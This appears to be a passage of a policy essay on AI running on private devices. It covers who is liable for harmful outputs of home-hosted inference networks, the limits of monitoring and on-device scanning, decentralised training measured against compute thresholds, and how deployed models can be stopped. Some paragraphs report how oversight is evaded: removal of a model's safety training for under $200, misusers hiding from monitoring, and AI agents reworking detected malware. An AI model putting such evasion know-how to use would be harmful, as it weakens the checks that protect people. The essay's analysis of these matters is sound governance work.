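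The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a model and a company builds it into a paid app, the company, not the volunteers, answers for defects in the model. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a large company that publishes open weights to attract customers to its other services, since that looks commercial even if the download is free. Some open-weight licences also restrict what people may do with the model, while the recitals describe open-source software as free to use, modify and redistribute.

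A host who only runs an approved program is not its manufacturer, but becomes one by substantially modifying a model, for instance by retraining it to give medical advice, and then offering it to other people. The directive also prevents manufacturers from using contract terms to limit what they owe an injured person, so a coordinator can't use its contract with hosts to pass its liability to them.

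When a software manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A Spanish host who runs an American program for American customers doesn't count as an importer, because they haven't put it on the market. If there is no importer or representative, an injured person may have to pursue the American company.

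### Is an encrypted prompt personal data for the host?

Data protection law fits Berg's complaint better than product liability does. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask for corrections and claim compensation for distress. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint under the accuracy rule on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had falsely said had murdered two of his children.

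These duties fall mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The man who asks about Berg for his own purposes is neither, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. He loses that exemption when he posts the answer on an open forum.

The household exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the tools for private activity. According to Europrivacy, the EDPB advises that neither the maker of smart glasses nor the provider of a linked app can transfer its obligations to the wearer. By the same reasoning, the coordinator would probably be the controller when a private requester uses the network. A host who processes strangers' prompts for money can hardly call it a household activity, even if the Mac is at home.

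A host might object that they see only encrypted prompts, never personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave some support to this kind of argument in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court explained that such data may be personal for the SRB, which can connect them to people, but anonymous for a recipient who can't.

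The ruling helps only recipients who can't identify anyone. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the comments would have been personal data for Deloitte if it had been able to undo the coding or identify the commenters in another way. A Darkbloom host's Mac decrypts the prompt, and a determined host might get past the protections.

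The host's promise not to look adds little protection. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft published for consultation in July 2026, treats a contractual ban as weaker than a legal one and useful only alongside technical protection.

The same draft raises a more serious problem for hosts because, when one party processes data on another's behalf, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the controller's position. If the coordinator or a business customer can identify the people in a prompt, the prompt is personal data for the host too, and the host is a processor. Otherwise, companies could avoid the GDPR by sending encrypted data to contractors who can't read it.

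A host could still argue that the coordinator's locked program does the processing and that the host supplies only a machine and electricity, like a landlord who rents out a server room and has no key. The argument has some force when the host has no access, but it is weaker for someone who installed the program, agreed to run jobs and receives payment for each one. The EDPB has not dealt with home inference directly, so the question remains open.

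The EDPB's closest guidance, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), concerns blockchains, which are shared databases that many independent machines maintain. The board insists that spreading control over many parties is no excuse for failing to comply with the GDPR. It prefers systems in which an authority decides who may take part, because responsibility is then clearer. Darkbloom's coordinator, which checks each Mac before sending it work, resembles such an authority. Responsibility is harder to assign in systems that anyone can join. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 draft accepted that the separate machines in these systems might be controllers, and encouraged their operators to form a legal entity if they jointly decide the purposes of the processing.

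Being a processor would be demanding for a person with a laptop, who would need a suitable contract, adequate security and a way to report data breaches. But a processor is liable for damage only if it breaks the rules for processors or ignores the controller's lawful instructions. When a business customer uses the network, the coordinator may be a processor, with the hosts working under it. In that case, the coordinator remains fully liable to the customer for what the hosts do.

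The Commission proposed writing a version of the Court's approach into the GDPR, so that whether data are personal would depend on who holds them. By May 2026 the member states' draft had dropped that change, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Even if the change were restored, it might not help hosts who work on a coordinator's behalf.

### Is a host a "mere conduit"?

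People don't generally sue the post office for delivering a defamatory letter. EU law similarly protects internet providers from liability when they only transmit what other people send, and calls them "mere conduits". A host who can't read the prompts might hope for the same protection.

The leading case involved someone quite like a host. Tobias McFadden sold and rented lighting and sound equipment near Munich and offered free Wi-Fi without a password. In 2010 somebody used it to share music illegally, and Sony Music demanded compensation from McFadden. In *McFadden v Sony Music* (2016), the Court of Justice held that he could claim the exemption because he had offered the Wi-Fi to attract customers, so he did not owe Sony damages for what a stranger had done. But a court could order him to protect the connection with a password and make users identify themselves to get the password.

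The exemption is now in Article 4 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It covers a service that transmits information provided by its users, as long as the service doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. A Darkbloom host doesn't start the job or choose who gets the answer. Hosts also know even less than McFadden did about what passes through their equipment.

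The host's case differs from McFadden's, whose Wi-Fi network delivered the same music its user supplied. The man asking about Berg supplied a question, and the host's Mac generated an accusation that did not exist before. Generating a reply is more than transmission, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

The host can fairly say that they didn't choose the words of the accusation, just as McFadden didn't choose the song. This is a good reason not to blame them, and it matters in court even without the exemption, because Berg would still have to prove that the host did something unlawful. Under a traditional rule of American law, for example, a person who merely delivers someone else's defamatory material is liable only if they know or have reason to know what it says.

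Being a conduit may not protect anyone from data protection claims. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice considered a Romanian website where an unknown person had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. The court held that the website's operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, and that the protection for online intermediaries did not excuse breaches of the GDPR. The website had much more control over its advertisements than a host has over encrypted prompts, so coordinators have more reason than hosts to worry about the ruling.

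Criminal cases against Tor volunteers show how much a host's knowledge matters. William Weber, an Austrian, ran exit servers, which make Tor's final connection to websites. Police searched his home in 2012 after someone had sent images of child abuse through one of them. In 2014 a court in Graz convicted him of assisting the crime and gave him a three-month suspended sentence. The court relied partly on chat messages in which Weber had mentioned that people could use his services to store such images, though he said the prosecution had taken the messages out of context. The judgment therefore suggests that a host who jokes about the network's criminal uses may lose their best defence, that they didn't know about the crime, but it doesn't establish that running an exit server is itself a crime.

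An innocent volunteer can also suffer before anyone establishes the facts. In April 2017, Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher who ran a Tor exit server, because online calls for violence had come from his internet address. He spent months in jail and under house arrest before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2018. This risk is lower for a Darkbloom host, because answers go back through the coordinator and the requester posts them from a different address. It is much higher for a player whose game secretly lends out their connection.

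In March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about liability for supplying a service that others misuse. Music companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers who shared songs illegally. Cox had received over 160,000 notices about these customers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but all nine justices sided with Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is liable for contributing to other people's infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the company encouraged infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

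Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have rejected an older test that held a party liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but wanted to preserve other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

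A host looks safe under this test. Cox knew which accounts the notices concerned and could have closed them, while a host knows nothing about particular requesters. A host who joined a network advertised as a way to copy films might not be safe.

But *Cox* is about helping someone else to infringe. If a model reproduces a song's lyrics, a music company could claim that the host infringed directly because the host's machine made the copy. The host could reply by citing a 2008 federal appeals court ruling on a service from the cable company Cablevision, which recorded television programmes on its own machines when customers asked it to. The court held that the customer who pressed the button had made the copy. A requester also starts the process that produces the copy, but may not expect the lyrics, whereas Cablevision's customers knew which programme they would get.

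None of this settles Berg's claim, because *Cox* concerns copyright and she alleges defamation. The main American protection against defamation claims over online content is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It shields online services from claims over information that someone else provided, but it doesn't protect anyone who helped create that information, even "in part". Courts have yet to settle whether it protects AI companies from claims about what their models write. A host has a better argument than the model developer, since the host had no influence over the model's training.

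### Does spreading the work leave nobody accountable?

Each party in the network can offer Berg a plausible excuse. The model developer never saw the prompt, the host couldn't read it, and the coordinator didn't write any of the answer. The man who posted the answer trusted a service he had paid for. If people must answer only for what they knew and controlled, blame could be spread so thinly that nobody owes her anything.

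The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who is to blame for the result. AI adds another complication because no person wrote the accusation. The model may have fabricated it even if everyone involved behaved reasonably.

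There may be no guilty individual, but that doesn't mean nobody should answer for the output. The coordinator divided the work so that one machine would hold the prompt, its owner would not see it and nobody would keep a copy. It may have had good reasons, since requesters want privacy. But a company that designs a system in which no participant can know enough to be blamed should not be able to use that ignorance as a defence. The coordinator can also spread the cost of rare accidents over all its customers, which a host earning a few dollars a month can't do.

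Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. The EDPB notes in its draft on anonymisation that a party can be a joint controller under the GDPR without access to the data. So a coordinator would not escape its duties just by redesigning the network so that the coordinator could not read prompts.

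If the coordinator must answer for the whole, fear of lawsuits may lead it to read and store everyone's prompts, which would destroy the privacy that requesters came for. Courts could reduce this risk by asking whether it took reasonable precautions, such as automatic filters in the locked program and a quick response to complaints. The cost of claims might also drive out small networks and leave the market to a few large companies. That would be a real loss, but it is unfair to avoid it by letting people like Berg subsidise cheap inference.

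The coordinator's responsibility also shouldn't excuse the others. The man still has to answer for posting the accusation, and the coordinator should be able to recover money from a host who tampered with the program. Berg needs one party that must respond to her, so that she can complain without first finding out which of several hundred Macs generated the sentence.

The hardest case is a network without a coordinator. *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for one. Independent participants supply the machines, store parts of the model, route requests and check the results, and no single organisation has to control any of these jobs. Participants sign a record of the work they accept, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a signature ties a participant to a statement and doesn't prove that they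 ran the model correctly. Berg might identify every machine that helped generate the accusation and still not know what went wrong.

Even this network needs someone to publish a signed description of the model and someone to set the rules for admitting machines and changing the software. Wang and colleagues concede that their design can't by itself decentralise a model's ownership, licensing or governance, and they want each network to disclose which functions remain under central control. Whoever performs those functions is the natural party to answer for the whole network, and calling it decentralised should not change that.

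Volunteers could still publish a network's model and software free of charge and change its rules by a vote of anonymous participants. The open-source exclusion might then protect the volunteers, and Berg could find nobody to sue except the man on the forum. If he had no money, she would bear the loss. A levy on each request could pay for a compensation fund, but a small network would raise very little. At Darkbloom's level of business in May 2026, a 10% levy would have raised about $12 a month. A better safeguard is to require that an organisation with enough money or insurance to pay claims accept responsibility before a network opens to the public.

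## What can be monitored when AI runs on private devices

Anna Berg found out about the false accusation because the man posted it on a forum. Many harmful uses of AI are less public, and no one can be held responsible for an output that goes unnoticed.

A company can monitor individual uses of a model, meaning who asked for what and how the model replied. It can also monitor how a deployed model behaves across all its users, such as how often it gives dangerous medical advice, regardless of who asked. A government may want to detect large training runs so that it learns about powerful models before anyone uses them. Moving AI onto private devices makes individual uses very hard to monitor, but so far it has done much less to hide large training runs.

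### What a cloud provider sees

When someone uses a model in a company's data centre, each prompt and answer passes through the company's servers and is linked to the user's account. Anthropic uses classifiers to check prompts and answers for signs of harm, and other tools to summarise large numbers of conversations and find patterns in them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators then work out what a suspicious user was doing, identify them where the evidence allows, and ban their accounts.

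Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt any that was detected. Many steps in such an operation look innocent by themselves, such as registering a website or asking how an email system works, and an investigator becomes suspicious only after seeing what else the same account has done.

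Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys. An attacker also stole a key to a victim's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so even a provider with complete logs may link misuse to the wrong user. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so its report can't show how much misuse went undetected.

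If these groups had run an open-weight model on their own computers, they would have had to accept a weaker model, but its developer would have had no prompts to check, no account to ban, and no way to connect requests made on different days. Their attacks would still have left traces on the victims' side, which investigators can study whichever model the attacker used. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July on the espionage group's method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi.

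The lack of logs also protects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks a local model about a medical symptom or a violent partner leaves no record with a company, and that privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model at home.

### Filters, statistics and attestation

A software maker can ship safety measures with the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a program can add a classifier that blocks others. These measures work on careless and curious users, who are probably the great majority, but not on a determined owner who controls the files. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. A filter also prevents misuse more than it monitors it, because nobody else learns what it has blocked unless the program reports back.

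Statistics can reveal how a model behaves without exposing individual owners. Suppose a software maker wants to know on what share of laptops its model gave a dangerous answer about medicines last month. The program on each laptop checks the answers locally and then tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the program reports the truth. If it lands tails, the program tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Any single "yes" may be pure chance, so it reveals little about that laptop's owner. But if the true share is $q$, then

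$$\text{share reporting yes} = \frac{q}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

If 25.5% of a million laptops report "yes", the estimate of $q$ is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Secure aggregation could produce a more precise total.

The software maker could use these figures to discover that an update had made the model worse, but not to find the one owner in a million who is planning an attack, because a single case is smaller than the margin of error. An owner can also alter the program to send false reports. Collecting the reports means getting information from the device, so in the EU the software maker would probably need consent under Article 5(3).

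Attestation can detect altered programs, but only when the device's owner wants something in return for taking part, as Darkbloom's hosts want paid work. A software maker could similarly refuse an online service to any laptop that fails the check. Someone who runs open weights offline doesn't need anyone's approval, so they have no reason to take part. Even a successful check doesn't show what people ask the program to do.

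### Scanning on the device

The remaining substitute is to search the device itself and report the findings. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to do this for images of child sexual abuse. Before an iPhone uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, it would calculate a fingerprint of the photo that stayed the same if someone resized it. The phone would compare this fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by child safety organisations. Apple could learn nothing about an account's matches until there were around 30. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report the account if they confirmed the matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

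Apple argued that this was more private than searching every photo on a server, since the company would never see the photos that didn't match, but critics were unconvinced. Within weeks, developers had found the fingerprinting code in the iPhone's software and made harmless pictures with the same fingerprints as other pictures. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches.

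That October, Hal Abelson and 13 other computer scientists and security experts set out the wider case against scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that criminals could alter images to avoid detection, that the scanner would give hackers a new way into the phone, and that it would search everyone's device without grounds for suspicion. They also warned that nothing in the technology limits it to images of child abuse. A government could order a company to add political images to the list, and owners would have no way to tell, because a fingerprint doesn't show what picture it came from.

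The objection that criminals would escape is less persuasive, because a system that catches only careless offenders still catches some. The risk of expansion is harder to answer. Apple promised to refuse orders to expand the scanning, but that promise is weak protection if a law compels Apple to comply. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter, it made much the same argument as its critics, that scanning for one kind of content opens the way to mass surveillance.

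Similar proposals are still under negotiation in the EU. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law on child sexual abuse, called Chat Control by its opponents, that would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and recipient can read these, so in practice a company would have to scan them on people's devices. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a report that in November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the duty to scan all private messages from their position. By June 2026 the governments and the European Parliament were arguing over whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan those under suspicion, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a round of talks in late September ended without agreement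 on private chats.

The EU temporarily allows companies to scan unencrypted messages if they choose. It renewed this permission in July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Microsoft can search Outlook, Google can search Gmail and Meta can search Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026).

By late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). If the exclusion survives, the law will give companies no reason to build scanners into phones. Negotiators had not settled whether voluntary scanning may look for new images and for grooming, or whether a judge must approve it. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*,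 reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

Scanning people's prompts to a local model would be harder than the image scanning Apple planned. Apple had a list of known images, but there is no list of dangerous prompts, so a classifier would have to judge text it had never seen. Suppose 100 of every 10 million prompts are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 dangerous prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its reports would be right. Waiting for 30 flagged prompts from the same user, as Apple planned to do with images, would remove most of the errors, but someone seeking help with a weapon may need to ask only once or twice.

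### Does monitoring fail if owners can refuse?

The failure of Apple's plan suggests a general argument against trying to monitor private devices:

1. Monitoring a private device requires access to it.
2. Access requires the owner's consent.
3. The owners most worth monitoring will refuse.
4. So monitoring by consent fails.

The first premise is true of prompts typed into a local model, but not of much else a regulator might want to know, such as which models people are downloading, who runs a network of hosts, or who has bought ten thousand chips.

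The second premise is right about routine monitoring by companies, but police with a warrant can search a laptop without the owner's consent. They need grounds for suspicion to get a warrant, though, and when the model runs locally, those grounds have to come from outside the device.

Criminals are less careful than the third premise implies. The groups in Anthropic's report used a service that openly bans people for misuse, presumably because Claude was better or more convenient than anything they could run themselves. The man who searched 1.8 million apps even exposed the address of his own server. But as local models improve, criminals have less reason to put up with a monitored service. Many harms also come from users with nothing to hide, such as a clinic whose transcription model invents symptoms, and these users have good reason to accept monitoring.

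Refusals distort the results if misusers refuse monitoring more often than other owners do. Suppose 100 of a million owners misuse a model. If 60% of the other owners agree to monitoring but only 5% of the misusers do, the software maker will find 5 cases among about 600,000 owners, or one in 120,000. The true rate is one in 10,000. A company that published the lower figure as evidence of safety would mislead people, even though the figure is accurate for the owners it monitored.

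Monitoring by consent won't catch a competent person who runs a model at home and wants to hide it. Whether society can tolerate this depends on what the model can do. Developers of open-weight models have good reason to test them thoroughly before release, because they can't watch for problems afterwards as a cloud provider can.

### Points of oversight outside the device

Several kinds of company can observe AI on private devices without looking inside any of them.

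| Who is watching | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Which models people publish and how often others download them | Copies that people pass on directly, and all later use |
| App stores | Which apps contain a model, what they claim to do, and users' complaints | Programs from elsewhere, and what owners type |
| Coordinators | Hosts, requesters, the amount of work and sometimes the prompts | Anything outside their network |
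| Payment companies | Who pays a network and whom it pays | Free services and some cryptocurrencies |
| Chip makers and sellers | Large orders | What buyers do with the chips, and most resales |

Hugging Face, the largest repository of open-weight models, publishes download counts and lets developers require people to share contact details before downloading. The counts are useful for learning which models have spread widely, and the contact details for warning users about a fault. Neither helps much in finding criminals, who can get the file from somebody else.

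Coordinators are better placed to notice misuse, even if they never read a prompt. Darkbloom's records contain no text, but they would still show an account suddenly sending a million short requests to a model that writes emails. That would look suspicious, although the account might belong to a shop confirming orders.

Payment companies can influence what people share. In May 2025 a card processor cut off Civitai, a site where people exchange image models, because of its explicit content. The same month, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. But payment companies aren't accountable to the public, and they may force out lawful material because that is cheaper than examining it. A regulator that follows published rules can make better use of their records.

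Chip sales are of little use for monitoring households. Shops sell millions of graphics cards to people who play games, so a register of owners would reveal almost nothing about what those people run on them. Large orders of data centre chips are much more informative, because training a leading model still takes huge numbers of them.

### Why rules on training assume large sites

According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips training a model together may need to share results several times a second, so developers have traditionally put them all in one data centre with very fast connections. These data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls them an attractive lever for AI governance because they are easy to detect and only a few companies own them.

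Lawmakers have therefore based rules on computing power, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual sums. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than $10^{26}$. Researchers estimate the total with a simple formula:

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The law counts the operations wherever they take place, so spreading a run over a hundred homes wouldn't exempt it, but a regulator might not find out about the run.

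Home connections seem far too slow for training with ordinary methods, but researchers have found ways to send much less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with ordinary methods and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trains a full copy of the model for 20 minutes and then shares a summary of the changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Sharing takes 70 seconds, so the chips are working about 94.5% of the time.

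### What scattered training has achieved

The table compares four runs. Its compute figures come from the formula, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured theirs.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's $10^{25}$ | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.6% | Up to 112 H100 data centre chips |
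| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.8% | About 17 participants at a time, each expected to have at least eight B200 data centre chips |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.3% | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus the company's own |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.007% | 48 A100 data centre chips |

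Orion-100B has the most weights but used by far the least compute. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the run was a test of the system, and that the company stopped it after about two days because of the cost. Covenant-72B is the most substantial of the four. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a data centre model from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it may seem old-fashioned now.

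In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered runs used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Scattered runs had been growing about 20 times a year, compared with about 5 times for leading ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five and a half years, shrinking fourfold each year. Epoch AI doubts that it will close this decade, because organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips and the big companies have no reason to join them. It estimates that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. At 20 times a year, the largest run of 2026 should have used roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP, but none of those in the table came close. Prime Intellect also did its later INTELLECT-3 run centrally.

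A training run spread across many private devices could cross a legal threshold long before it matched the leading models, because the threshold is fixed while the compute used to train those models keeps growing. Epoch AI compares such a run with Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that performed $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, a volunteer network could in principle reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about 48 days, which would bring the model under the AI Act's strictest rules. A real network would have to be larger to sustain that rate, because training needs far more communication between devices than Folding@home's calculations did.

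Researchers disagree about how much this matters for governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade. It also discusses the researcher Mueller's more sceptical view that governing AI computing power would require total control of distributed computing and is unrealistic at best. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, agrees that registering only large sites leaves a gap, but thinks that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections could largely fill it. Rahman's view is more convincing for now, because a regulator tracking runs near the frontier needs to follow large quantities of specialised chips, not home computers.

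Training thresholds also don't cover what happens after a model is trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments may together use as much computing power as one very large one, without any of them being big enough to detect. It recommends that policymakers treat decentralised inference as a main case rather than an exception. That seems right for networks that private owners take part in, since a Mac that answers strangers' prompts won't appear in a count of training compute.

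### How much of the hardware belongs to consumers?

Most of the chips used in decentralised training runs have come from data centres, although accounts of these runs often describe ordinary people pooling their computers. Anyone could join Covenant-72B without permission, but Cruz says that renting the required eight chips costs about $50 an hour and that "almost no one can join". Orion-100B ran on rented chips in five American data centres, and Macrocosmos lists the use of consumer machines as a later stage of the project.

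Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular image of a model trained on people's own computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how 330 outside machines helped to train it over 40 days in May and June 2026. The company admitted only consumer and professional graphics cards, apart from one data centre model. The RTX 4090 and 5090, two cards popular with gamers, were used in 55% of the machines.

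But the type of card doesn't show who owned the machine. Half of the machines had 504 GB or more of ordinary memory, and the minimum for joining was 80 GB, while a good gaming PC has perhaps 32 or 64 GB. The median download speed, 703 megabits a second, is possible at home but well above average. Many of these "consumer" cards were therefore probably in servers that someone rented or ran as a business. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines to hold parts of the model, alongside about 60 from outsiders at any time, and it kept the first and last parts entirely on its own hardware.

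The run was also easy to observe. Avraham and colleagues explain that Pluralis had to admit each outside machine and recorded which were present and whether they were doing their assigned part, though it could not inspect them directly. A public website showed the model's progress, the number of machines and where they were. An organiser who needs help from strangers has to advertise for it, so a regulator could have learned about this run by visiting the website.

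## Who can stop AI that runs on private devices

A regulator who discovers a harmful model or network still needs a way to stop it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can switch it off for everyone within minutes. When copies run on millions of private devices, four parties can each stop part of the work.

| Who acts | How | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Switches off the feature, removes the program or unplugs the device | The same model on everyone else's devices |
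| The software maker | Sends an update that disables a feature or deletes the model | Devices that are offline or refuse updates, and copies of the weights that owners have saved |
| The coordinator | Stops sending work to hosts | The weights and programs on hosts' machines, and other networks |
| The state | Orders a company to withdraw the model, or gets a court's permission to act on devices directly | Copies that the company can't reach, and companies in other countries |

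Owners can stop AI most reliably, but only on their own devices and only when they know what it is doing. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site about online crime, points out that the average person has no easy way to tell whether something in their home is carrying strangers' internet traffic. An off switch may also not stop every AI feature. Some of Chrome's AI features don't use the model on the computer and may keep running after the owner removes it, according to Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. Uren (2026) reports in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has announced a broader control, a single page of settings that can block all present and future generative AI features. Deleting a model may also not be permanent, as when Chrome downloaded its model again.

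A coordinator can act faster than a software maker because it doesn't have to change anything on the devices. If Darkbloom's coordinator dropped a model from its approved list, no Mac on the network would receive another prompt for it, though hosts could still run the model for themselves. In federated learning, the coordinator can end the training rounds, but that doesn't remove the finished model from people's phones or one person's influence from the model.

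None of the other three can reach open weights in a program that doesn't update itself. If the developer removes the file from Hugging Face, new users have to find it elsewhere, but existing copies still work.

### How quickly an update reaches the devices

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many copies survive when a software maker sends an update that deletes a model:

$$\text{copies left after } t \text{ days} = N\left[(1-a) + a\,e^{-\lambda t}\right]$$

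$N$ is the number of devices with the model, $a$ is the share that accept updates, and $\lambda$ is the daily rate at which devices check for updates. The first term in the brackets represents devices that never accept the update, and the second represents those that will accept it but haven't checked in yet.

Suppose 100 million laptops have the model, 97% accept updates, and $\lambda$ is 0.3, so about 26% of the waiting laptops check in each day. These values are invented.

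| Days after the update | Copies left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 million |
| 7 | 15 million |
| 14 | 4.5 million |
| 30 | 3 million |

The last 3 million copies remain indefinitely. If laptops checked in about once a day ($\lambda = 1$), only 3.1 million copies would be left after a week, but the final number would be the same. If 99% of laptops accepted updates but didn't check in more often, 13 million copies would be left after a week and 1 million would remain in the long run. Frequent checks therefore matter most in an emergency, while complete removal depends on the few owners who refuse updates.

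Real devices would probably take longer, because the formula assumes they all check in at the same rate. Suppose a tenth of the laptops that accept updates are spare machines that check in about once a month. Then 21 million copies would be left after a week and 6.6 million after 30 days.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of danger. It includes copies on forgotten laptops that nobody uses, while someone who turned off updates to keep the model is much more likely to run it. If the weights are public, the number can rise after the developer withdraws them, since news of a ban may prompt people to save the file.

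### Apple's news summaries

Apple used an update to stop a faulty AI feature in January 2025. The feature condensed notifications on newer iPhones into short summaries. As Willison (2024) understood it, a small Apple model wrote them on the phone itself. In December 2024, some readers saw a summary under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. Another summary turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

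The BBC complained to Apple in December but got no response until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. After more criticism, it disabled summaries for all news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, and the public version followed on 27 January. Phones on older versions presumably kept summarising the news until their owners updated them or turned the feature off.

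Apple told owners about the change but didn't ask them, so even people who liked the summaries and knew they could be wrong lost them. This is easy to defend because the feature was optional, losing it was a minor inconvenience, and its mistakes damaged the reputation of news organisations that had never agreed to it.

Apple stopped one use of its model and kept the others. The model still summarised notifications from other apps, with the summaries now in italics. A software maker whose model serves many features can often respond this way, and owners lose much less than they would if the model were deleted.

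The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of false headlines, a standard no language model can meet. Apple brought the summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, labelled as written by AI. A screen let owners accept or refuse summaries for each category of app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). This asked owners for their consent in a better way than the original release did, but it gave the news organisations no more say than before.

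### The PlugX malware

Apple could reach its customers' phones because it supplies their operating system. The FBI had no software of its own on the thousands of American computers infected with PlugX, so it made the malware delete itself. PlugX is not AI, but the operation is a precedent for a government deleting software from private computers without asking their owners.

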